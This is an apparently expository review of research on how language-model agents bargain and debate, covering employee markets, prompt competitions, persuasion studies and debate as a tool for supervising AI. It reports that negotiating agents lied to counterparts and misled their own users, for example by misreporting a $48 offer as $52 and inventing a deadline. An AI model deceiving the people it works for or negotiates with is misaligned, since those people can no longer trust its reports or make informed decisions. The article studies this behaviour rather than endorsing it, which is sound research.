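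Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the agents did all the haggling. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Among items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average price, which was about 20 dollars. The employees with Haiku agents did not notice that they were doing worse.

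A stronger model from another company may not have the same advantage. Liang and Xu found that when two OpenAI models negotiated, using the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer instead of GPT-5.2 reduced the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2%. But across companies, more capable models did not reliably gain more. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to models from other companies, the lowest share of any seller. When Qwen models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer took 70% on average, compared with 50% for Google's models and 40% for OpenAI's. Qwen models apparently concede a lot as sellers, and averaging their buyer and seller results in self-play would hide this.

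Yale University has publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which might help settle which bargains best. But Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) does not name the models or the winner.

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's instructions matter. In the December market, employees' requests for a friendly or an aggressive style made little difference. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but only because they set higher opening prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second market, in which employees' agents traded books. Anthropic re-ran it dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

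In Liang and Xu's game, by contrast, the discount factors in the instructions had the strongest influence on who got the larger share, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design explained. The strategy in the prompt was also a central influence in an open competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, which Liang and Xu also cite. These findings are compatible if the content of the instructions matters. A request to be tough changes an agent's tone, whereas a discount factor that both parties know changes how much each expects to lose by waiting, and therefore which offers it should accept.

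### Rigid openings and erratic concessions

Other studies look at how models bargain as well as what they gain. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. Some have one product and others several. The conditions include sellers who may deceive, a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. The researchers score the buyer with a formula called MERIT:

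MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the gap between the buyer's limit and the price, divided by the gap between the limit and the seller's cost. Negotiation power (NP) is the reduction from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between that opening price and the seller's cost. Acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to match the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. MERIT predicted these judgements better than profit did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68, where guessing scores 0.50.

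Suppose a camera costs the seller 300 dollars, the seller asks for 600, and the buyer will pay at most 500. If the buyer gets the right camera for 450, CS is 50/200, NP is 150/300 and AR is 1, for a MERIT score of about 1.8. If the buyer pays the full 500, the score is still about 1.4, because much of it comes from getting the right camera. The formula may describe what shoppers care about, but it measures bargaining skill only roughly. Across the nine markets, GPT-4o averaged 1.25 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the highest scorer, averaged 1.38.

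The individual negotiations are better evidence of shallow strategy. One GPT-4o mini buyer offered 480 dollars, dropped to 475 and then 450, then went back up to 480 and agreed. People who bargain rarely lower an offer they have already made, because they gain nothing by it and the seller learns that waiting may make things worse. The seller's opening price, or anchor, also affected what the models paid. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of 445 dollars for a camera when the seller opened at 550, 432 when the seller opened at 520, and 423 when the model made the first offer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, paid slightly more when it went first. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later models may be more consistent.

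*LLM Rationalis?*, a paper from December 2025, compares four models with human negotiators. It describes each bargainer's concessions with an S-shaped curve to measure when the concessions come and how rigid the bargainer is. In six of the scenarios, one party had more power than the other. People adapted smoothly to the situation and inferred what their opponents were doing. The models opened at one extreme of the zone of possible agreement and held to fixed targets, however strong their position was.

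An extreme opening offer can work when only the price is at stake and the other party has no better alternative, as it did for the aggressive sellers in Anthropic's December market. Using the same opening is a mistake when the other party can easily walk away.

### When the user joins in

An agent can also get a poor deal because it doesn't know what its user wants. In Anthropic's book market, each agent had a short chat with its user and then ranked the books for them. When comparing two books, the agent picked the one its user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly.

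Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when the user stays available during the talks. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half the runs, the agents worked from written descriptions of their users' preferences. In the other half, one of the two agents had to learn the preferences by consulting its user privately, and the user had to approve the deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

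Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale and 25.9% in a game where two players split $100, but close to zero in two games where the parties divide several kinds of goods that they value differently. In the sale and the split, one party's gain is the other's loss, so the user seems to have helped the agent claim value more than create it. Agents with a user also made more extreme opening offers on average, and these were associated with higher payouts.

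The advice seems to have produced the gain. The gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was 7.0% when the user gave real answers before the talks and stock replies afterwards. The gain cannot have come only from a stronger model helping a weaker one, because GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6% more when the same model played its user. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which was not significant. Real users may give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra, so they could benefit less.

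The agents also behaved worse when a user was present. They were about twice as likely to mislead or pressure the other party, or to introduce terms that were not up for negotiation. In 14.3% of games, an agent mistreated its own user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Some of the increase in misconduct was inevitable, since an agent without a user has no user to mistreat. But that does not explain the rise in misconduct towards the other party. Pan and colleagues found that this rise persisted when the user sent only stock replies, and also after they adjusted for the length of the conversation.

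Pan and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the misconduct, so the exact rates depend on its judgement. They found no correlation between misconduct and payouts, so a benchmark that recorded only the final deal would have missed the misconduct.

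## How much of a bargaining gain comes from what is said?

Many negotiation scores depend only on the final terms. A party can improve those terms through persuasion, but also through a high opening offer, patience or accurate arithmetic. To measure how much persuasion contributes, researchers have to separate the effect of the words from that of the offers.

### How a study could separate words from offers

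The most direct method is to hold the offers fixed and vary the messages. Suppose a seller who will take no less than 400 dollars for a camera asks a fixed price of 520. Researchers randomly divide the buyers into two groups. Both see the price and a neutral description of the camera, but only one also sees a language model's reasons for paying that much. If 40% of buyers accept without the reasons, the seller gains an average of 48 dollars per buyer (40% of the 120-dollar gain on each sale). If 55% accept with the reasons, the average is 66 dollars. Since the groups differ in nothing else, the reasons add 18 dollars per buyer.

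Real haggling takes several rounds, and a good negotiator adapts each message to the last reply. Researchers can allow for this by letting a simple program set the prices, for example by dropping 10 dollars a round, while the model writes only the messages. The haggling system He and colleagues built in 2018 divides the work this way. Researchers could also vary the arguments and the tone separately to find out whether buyers respond to reasons or to friendliness.

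The effects of words and offers can also depend on each other. The table gives invented figures for a seller's average gain in dollars when researchers vary both the opening price and the message.

| | Price only | Price with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens at 500 | 60 | 66 |
| Seller opens at 580 | 70 | 90 |

In this example, giving reasons gains the seller 6 dollars after a low opening price and 20 after a high one, perhaps because an explanation makes a high price seem less outrageous. A seller who opens high and gives reasons gains 30 dollars more than one who does neither. Reasons alone account for 6 of those dollars and the higher opening price alone for 10. The other 14 appear only when the seller does both, so they can't be credited to either one separately.

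It would also help to ask the buyers privately what they think is the lowest price the seller would accept. If the seller's reasons raise a buyer's estimate from 450 to 500 dollars and she then pays more, he has probably persuaded her. If she pays more but her estimate hasn't changed, she may just have wanted the haggling to end. Even an offer made without any argument can affect the estimate, because a seller who refuses to go below 520 dollars seems close to his limit. Holding the offers fixed therefore measures only the influence that claims, arguments and tone add to that of the offers.

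The best-known studies of how language models talk while bargaining do not meet this standard, because their agents chose both their words and their offers. These studies can show whether a style of talking, or a habit of lying, is associated with better results.

### Pretending to be desperate

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of games in which language models split a shared sum, trade resources or haggle over a price. An agent told to pretend to be desolate and desperate increased its payoff by about 20% against a standard GPT-4.

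In the theory of cheap talk, a plea of this kind should achieve nothing, because an agent can make it whether or not it is true. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful, which may have led it to concede out of something like sympathy. But an agent that acts desperate may also make different offers, such as by asking for more or refusing to give way. The 20% includes the effects of both the plea and any change in offers. To isolate the plea's effect, researchers could add the desperate messages to offers from games in which the agent was calm.

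GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and newer models may respond differently. Later studies have mostly tested other styles, with mixed results.

### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a tournament in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the method and results. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so one could outperform another only because of its prompt or by chance.

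The 278 entrants ranged from beginners to experienced negotiators. They first practised on the sale of a used lamp, where they could watch their agents bargain and then revise their prompts. The organisers then tested the prompts on an unseen exercise, the sale of a used table, and told the entrants how their agents had done. Before the final, the entrants had five days to practise again, on the lamp sale and a rental contract. Each prompt had to work for any role, so entrants could not write separate instructions for buyers and sellers.

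In the final, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers combined each entrant's prompt with standard instructions, which told the agent it could walk away. They judged the agents on the value they claimed, the value they created with the other party, the impression they left and the number of messages they needed. The agents held 180,098 negotiations in total, exactly the number expected if each of the 254 agents in the preliminary round met every other agent once in each role, and the 197 finalists did the same in all three exercises.

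To measure warmth, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised being friendly, sociable and sympathetic to the other party's needs. To check the scores, one of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts. The team also scored dominance, roughly how forcefully a prompt told the agent to pursue its own interests. They treated warmth and dominance as separate qualities, so a prompt could score high on both.

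They then estimated how each quality was related to the results with a regression:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε

Here β₁ is the change in the outcome that goes with one more point of warmth when dominance stays the same, β₂ is the same for dominance when warmth stays the same, and ε is the part of the outcome that the two scores don't explain. The researchers used a logistic version of this equation to model whether a negotiation ended in a deal.

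Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all the exercises, and their opponents rated the negotiations more favourably. In the exercises with several issues, warm agents also earned more points for themselves and created more value with the other party. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

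Warm agents therefore did better mainly because they reached deals more often. An agent that reached no deal gained nothing in the price exercises and got 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the others. Suppose that in one of these other exercises, a cold agent earns 2,000 points per deal but reaches a deal only 60% of the time. Counting the 500 points for each failure, it averages 1,400. A warm agent that earns 1,800 points per deal and reaches one 90% of the time averages 1,670.

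Comparing only completed deals may also make warm agents look softer than they are. If a warm agent keeps a difficult opponent talking and gets a modest deal, its average falls, whereas a cold agent that loses the same opponent makes no deal, so its average doesn't change.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Although it was designed only to claim value, it did badly at that too, because other agents routinely walked away and it lost so many deals.

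"Therapist 2.0" did much better. It was good at reaching deals, creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression. Its instructions were to put rapport above everything else and behave like a therapist, but also to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. This mix of warmth and firm self-interest fits the finding that each quality helps in a different way.

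The regression doesn't account for the agents' offers, so it doesn't establish that friendly language persuades. An agent whose prompt stresses empathy may open with a more modest demand and concede sooner. That alone would produce more deals and a smaller gain from each one, which is the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Similarly, "The Art of the Deal" may have driven its opponents off with insulting demands, insulting language or both.

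Vaccaro and colleagues also searched the transcripts for signs of politeness and assertiveness. This examines the wording more directly, but the direction of cause is uncertain. People tend to thank someone who has just made them a good offer, and if language models do the same, polite words will be more common in negotiations that were already going well. A better test would compare negotiations in which the agents made similar offers but used different language. The researchers have promised to release all the transcripts, so others could run this test.

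Some of the most successful agents relied on methods that have little to do with persuasion. The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned privately before each negotiation about its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Its gains may have come just from choosing better offers. Another agent tricked its opponents into revealing private information. Once an opponent has revealed its limit, an agent can make an offer just inside it without arguing for it. This agent claimed a large share of the value but was among the worst 12% for the impression it left.

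The competition provides only limited evidence about people. In a separate part of the project, people negotiated with some of the agents and rated the experience. Their ratings correlated with those of AI agents at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. AI agents' ratings are therefore a rough guide to the impression a negotiator makes on people. But people who like a warm agent may not accept a worse price from it.

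Warmth may also matter less when one party has very poor alternatives to a deal. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports this caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. Such a party may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it, and a cold agent then no longer risks losing the deal.

### Anthropic's employee market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. It tested the effects of both the model and the negotiating style employees requested. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting its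 user again.

After a survey, Anthropic revealed which of the four parallel runs was real, and the employees exchanged the goods. In that run, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. They listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the two runs that mixed Opus with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so those runs are better causal evidence than the MIT regression, in which entrants chose their own prompts. Employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one run and a Haiku agent sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

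In the survey, employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Random assignment shows that the choice of model affected the results, but not how. In one example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer bargained it down. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference. Competition between buyers explains at least some of the rest, and the agents' arguments may have contributed little.

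Opus may also have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers. Anthropic warns that this could exaggerate its estimates of Opus's advantage in getting a good price for a given item. Finding a keen buyer is a useful sales skill, but it is different from persuading a reluctant one.

One employee tested something close to feigned desperation by asking for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, whose life would be much better with each purchase. Bargaining for a folding bicycle that needed repairs, the agent described its long walks on dusty trails and the holes in its boots. The seller's agent, running on Opus, had asked for 75 dollars. The buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on 65. In another run, the employee got the same bicycle for 38 dollars from a seller whose agent ran on Haiku. The seller's model seems to have mattered more than the sad story, though this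 is only one item.

Other employees asked for a friendly or an aggressive style. Anthropic used Claude to identify the aggressive requests in the interviews, then compared the results. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but the employees who requested this style had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. When Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer significant.

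This adjustment is closer to the ideal experiment than anything in the MIT regression, because it compares tough and gentle sellers after allowing for their starting prices. It is still weaker than an experiment, because employees who wanted an aggressive agent may have owned different kinds of things. Each employee also gave the same instructions in all four runs, so Anthropic could not compare an aggressive and a gentle sale of the same item. Anthropic describes the outcome as a fraction of the gap between the asking price and the lowest acceptable price but reports the effect in dollars, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

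The finding that aggressive buyers didn't pay less is also weaker than it appears. Anthropic estimated that they paid 56 cents more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly 4 dollars either way. With only 69 people in the market, the data can't rule out that aggression saved buyers as much as 3 dollars per item, which is more than the 2.45 dollars they saved by having Opus instead of Haiku. Anthropic says its result isn't conclusive, and cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which the way people prompted their agents did affect how well the agents performed.

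In Anthropic's book exchange, whose results the company published in September 2026, agents told to be as tough as possible got slightly better results, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. More cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book, and nobody had to persuade them to do so. The tough agents may likewise have gained by turning down swaps that others would have taken.

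### Why the results differ

The MIT and Anthropic results conflict less than they appear to. In the MIT competition, dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal. In Anthropic's market, items from aggressive sellers also sold for more, but not after Anthropic controlled for asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues did not control for asking prices in the MIT competition, and the advantage of dominant agents might shrink if they did. The book exchange also fits these results, since its cooperative agents sometimes gave up value to close a deal, as warm agents may have done in the MIT competition.

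The main disagreement is over whether a harsh style leads to fewer deals. It did in the MIT competition, but it had no clear effect on sales in Anthropic's market. One likely reason is that an MIT agent had a single negotiation with each opponent in each exercise and role, and got little or nothing if that negotiation failed. In Anthropic's market, a seller who annoyed one buyer could still sell the item to another, and that sale counted in full because Anthropic measured whether the item sold at all.

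The instructions also differed in strength. MIT entrants were competing for prizes and had days to develop a strategy, and some told their agents to be ruthless. Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in a short interview, which Claude then turned into instructions. One asked his agent to negotiate hard and start with a low offer, while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. A milder difference in style should have a smaller effect, which would be harder to detect in Anthropic's roughly 200 deals per run than in MIT's more than 180,000 negotiations.

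The models may matter too. The MIT agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while the market used two Claude models from late 2025. One model may end talks with a rude opponent while another responds only to the price. Researchers could test this by sending the same warm and harsh messages, with identical offers, to several models.

### Does lying pay?

Lying is the clearest case where words could matter separately from offers, because an invented rival bid can change only what the buyer believes. Zhu and colleagues looked for lies in the PieArena negotiations between different models, using an LLM judge that did not know which model had written each message.

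Lie rates differed widely among the unassisted models. Zhu and colleagues report about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 16% for Grok 3 and 11% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still got competitive results, so a model can bargain well without lying often.

Many models lied more when haggling only over a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in the scenarios with several issues and 50% in the price haggle. For o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, it rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that talk about a single price relies on claims the other party cannot check, such as the seller's costs, the urgency of the sale or another quote. With several issues, the parties can also discuss which terms matter most to them, and both may gain from being honest about that.

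Despite lying so much, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the weakest bargainers in the price scenario. GPT-5 was clearly the strongest.

Across all the negotiations between different models, however, the party that lied more than its opponent tended to get a larger share of the pie. Zhu and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in the gap between the two parties' lie rates was associated with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the pie. A full unit is the difference between two parties that lie equally often and a pair in which one always lies and the other never does. The average lie rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differ by only 0.29, which would correspond to less than 1 percentage point.

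A more useful figure is the effect of one standard deviation, a typical amount by which the gap varied between negotiations, which is about 1.9 percentage points. If the pie is 200 dollars, as in the example where the seller's limit is 400 and the buyer's is 600, lying more than the opponent by one standard deviation goes with an extra 3.80 dollars. The p-value of 0.001 means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association, but it doesn't mean the association is large.

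Zhu and colleagues also had an LLM judge score each agent's reputation, meaning how the agent would come across to others after the negotiation. Agents with a better reputation than their opponents got a smaller share of the pie. The effect of one standard deviation is only −1.8 percentage points. The coefficient for a full unit is −22.79 points, much larger than the one for lying, but reputation scores varied far less.

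Models did not need to be honest to earn a good reputation. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputation scores even though it lied roughly a third of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which lied even more, came close behind. An agent can lie politely, and an opponent that cannot check its claims may never find out.

None of this shows that lying causes a party to get a better deal, because Zhu and colleagues did not assign some agents to lie and others to tell the truth. An agent that bluffs about a rival bid may also open with a higher price and concede more slowly, and either habit could increase its share. Success could also lead to lying, if an agent that is already winning makes bolder claims to defend its position.

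The judge's scores are another source of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues checked them against scores from other LLM judges and from people, but acknowledge that some bias may remain. Reputation scores are especially vulnerable to bias. If the judge gives an agent a lower reputation score for driving a hard bargain, larger shares will be associated with worse reputations even when the agent said nothing objectionable.

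Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and payouts, but they counted many behaviors besides lying as misconduct, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. An experiment could settle the matter by keeping the offers the same and adding a true claim about a rival bid, a false one or none. Comparing the false claim with no claim would show how much the lie changed the payout, and comparing it with the true claim would show whether the other party could tell the difference.

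## How are debates judged, and how do language models fare against people?

Debate tests persuasion more directly than bargaining does, because debaters make no offers and can gain only from their arguments, their manner or the luck of which side they defend. But researchers use "debate" for tests that measure three different things: whether an outside judge names a debater the winner, whether an audience moves towards the debater's side, and whether the opponent's opinion changes. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the others.

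### Verdicts, swings and changed minds

In competitive debating, judges decide who argued better, and the rules ask them to set aside their own view of the motion, the statement under debate. Judges often do more than name a winner. For example, *DebateBench* (2025), a dataset for testing how well language models assess debates, uses British Parliamentary tournaments, whose official records include a score for each speech and a ranking of the teams. These scores measure debating skill, not whether the judge changed her mind about the motion.

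An audience vote measures opinion more directly. In many public debates, the audience votes on the motion before and after the speeches, and the side that gains more support wins. Suppose 100 people vote as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Against the motion | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Undecided | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The side against the motion wins on the swing in votes, because it gained 12 while the other side lost 2. If the organisers counted only the final vote, the side for the motion would win by more than two to one, because 68 of the 100 people still favour it.

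The totals don't show how many people switched sides. The ten undecided voters and two supporters may have joined the opposition while everyone else kept their position. But the totals would be the same if 15 supporters joined the opposition, and three opponents and all ten undecided voters joined the supporters. Two people switched sides in the first case, compared with 18 in the second. To tell these cases apart, the organisers have to record how each person voted before and after the debate.

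The starting vote also matters, because an unpopular position has more room to grow. The side for the motion could gain at most 30 votes, while the side against it could gain 80. Some undecided voters would also have picked a side after an hour's thought, whatever the speakers said, and a public debate rarely has an active control group to measure how many.

### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater, which Slonim and colleagues described in a 2021 paper, was the first fully autonomous debating system. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) explain that it searched a huge body of text for claims relevant to the motion, grouped them by theme and built short speeches from them. It spoke to lay audiences in a brief format that IBM devised for it and no tournament used. Roush and colleagues consider the format highly simplified, though their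 view may be influenced by having built a rival system.

Project Debater's best-known contest was in 2019, when it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won by gaining more support. According to the essay *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, whose author is a debater and judge, Natarajan offered fewer facts than the machine but framed them more convincingly and tied them more directly to his side of the motion.

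A single audience vote on a single motion is weak evidence of general ability. Still, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, similarly judge that the system as a whole was promising in competitive debates but fell short of human experts.

### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of a language model with skilled human debaters. The researchers entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five independent raters, who did not know who the debaters were, named a winner for each debate and scored each side from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The researchers also compared the raters' own views on the motion before and after the debate.

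The model's win rate was 51.2%. This probably counts the raters' individual verdicts (256 out of 500), because a hundred debates with one winner each would give a whole-number percentage. Chance could move the result by about 4 percentage points in either direction if all 500 verdicts were independent, and by more if raters of the same debate tend to agree. The model and the people were therefore about equally likely to win.

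The model ranked sixth on mean performance score among 21 debaters, the other 20 of them people. This looks better than its win rate of 51.2%, and the difference may be due to style. The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and convincingness. If the mean gives every quality equal weight, a clear and formal style would improve the model's rank even where it didn't win the rater's vote. The human ranks are also uncertain, since each person debated only five times on average.

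In this study, raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named the winner, whether that was the model or a person. A rater may have changed her mind because the winner's arguments were good, adjusted her opinion to match the verdict she had just given, or named a side the winner because it had persuaded her. The association doesn't show whether the verdicts changed the opinions or the opinions changed the verdicts.

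Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly two years before the paper appeared in May 2026, so the result is best read as a minimum for what language models can now do in this format. It also applies only to debates. In one-to-one chats, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded even champion debaters.

### Systems built for debating

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes Agent4Debate, a system built specifically for debating, in which several language-model agents work together on one side's case. The researchers collected 200 matches on 66 classic Chinese motions, involving Agent4Debate, simpler systems and ten human debaters. They calculated two sets of Elo ratings, one from human judges' verdicts and one from an automated judge's. They concluded that the best version of Agent4Debate was comparable to the human debaters, but with only ten people,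 the comparison depends heavily on who took part.

Roush and colleagues built DeepDebater for American policy debate, a school and college format with eight speeches and periods of cross-examination. One team proposes a specific plan, and the other argues that it would do harm or that a different plan would be better. Debaters support each claim with a "card", a quotation from a published source with a short summary of what it shows. DeepDebater's agents search more than three million cards from past tournaments, draft arguments and criticise one another's drafts.

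DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%) against cases that people had written in advance, with no expert there to adapt to its arguments. Google's Gemini, a language model, judged every round. Roush and colleagues then had two other language models judge the transcripts, and DeepDebater's win rates were 80% and 83%. These similar results don't show whether a human judge would have reached the same verdicts.

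Five human debate coaches scored three arguments by DeepDebater and three by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepDebater's arguments averaged 4.32 for quality and the human ones averaged 3.65. This suggests that the system can prepare good material, which is only part of debating.

### GPT-4 against the person it is trying to convince

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used no judge and instead measured whether debaters changed their opponents' minds. They recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and ran 600 debates, half between two people and half between a person and GPT-4.

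Each participant first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to argue for or against it. Each side had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards, the participant rated the proposition again. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The 30 propositions fell into three groups according to how strongly people felt about them. The experiment had 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

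Salvi and colleagues compared the results with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. They report the odds that participants, given their initial opinion, agreed more with their opponent after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
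| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than an ordinary human opponent. Without the data, GPT-4 may have been slightly worse than a person or considerably better.

An 81% increase in odds means a smaller percentage increase in probability. If 20% of people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a person, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.453, a probability of about 31%. That is 11 percentage points higher than the original 20%, a relative increase of a little over half.

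News reports often quoted another figure from the study, 64.4%. Nobody named a winner in these debates, so this isn't the share that GPT-4 won, although Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, reported that GPT-4 had outperformed its human opponents in 64% of debates. The figure applies only to GPT-4 with personal data and restates its odds as a probability, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%. It is the chance that a participant who debated that version of GPT-4 ended up agreeing more with the opponent than a similar participant who debated a person, leaving out ties. Ties are common on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 such pairs tied, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 and the person in about 21.

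Personal data may well make GPT-4 more persuasive, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The original paper concluded that the data helped, based on a direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and changed the p-value for this comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%.

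Arguing a side also affected the participants' own opinions. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Other research has found that people often become surer of an opinion when they express it. A debater in this kind of test has to overcome this effect in the opponent, so the same argument might move someone further in an ordinary chat.

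When people felt strongly about a proposition, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was smaller and no longer significant. The human opponents were not experts, and they had to defend whichever side they were assigned. To check whether arguing insincerely had made them less persuasive, Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only opponents who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data still had a significant advantage, although this sample was small.

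About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing or because they took good arguments as a sign of AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), however, found that knowing or suspecting that AI was involved made people more critical of the arguments. Both findings can hold, since a person may criticise an argument and still give some ground. The 2026 study also found that language models could sway participants and audiences but failed to show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

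### Can a debate help a judge find the truth?

Most motions in these contests have no agreed answer, so a verdict cannot be right or wrong. Other research uses questions with correct answers to test whether listening to a debate helps a judge find them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two equally capable systems defend different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the system with the true answer has an advantage, and a judge who could not solve the problem alone may still choose correctly.

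In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two copies of the same model debated for three rounds, each defending one answer. The debaters, unlike the judge, had read the story. They could quote it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

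Khan and colleagues compared debate with two other methods. In one, the judge answered without help. In the other, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model, the consultant, that had to defend an answer whether it was right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
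| Language-model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were. One method was to have a model write several versions of an argument and use the one that another model rated most convincing. They measured persuasiveness by how often judges chose a debater's answer when it faced different opponents, and converted the results to Elo ratings:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

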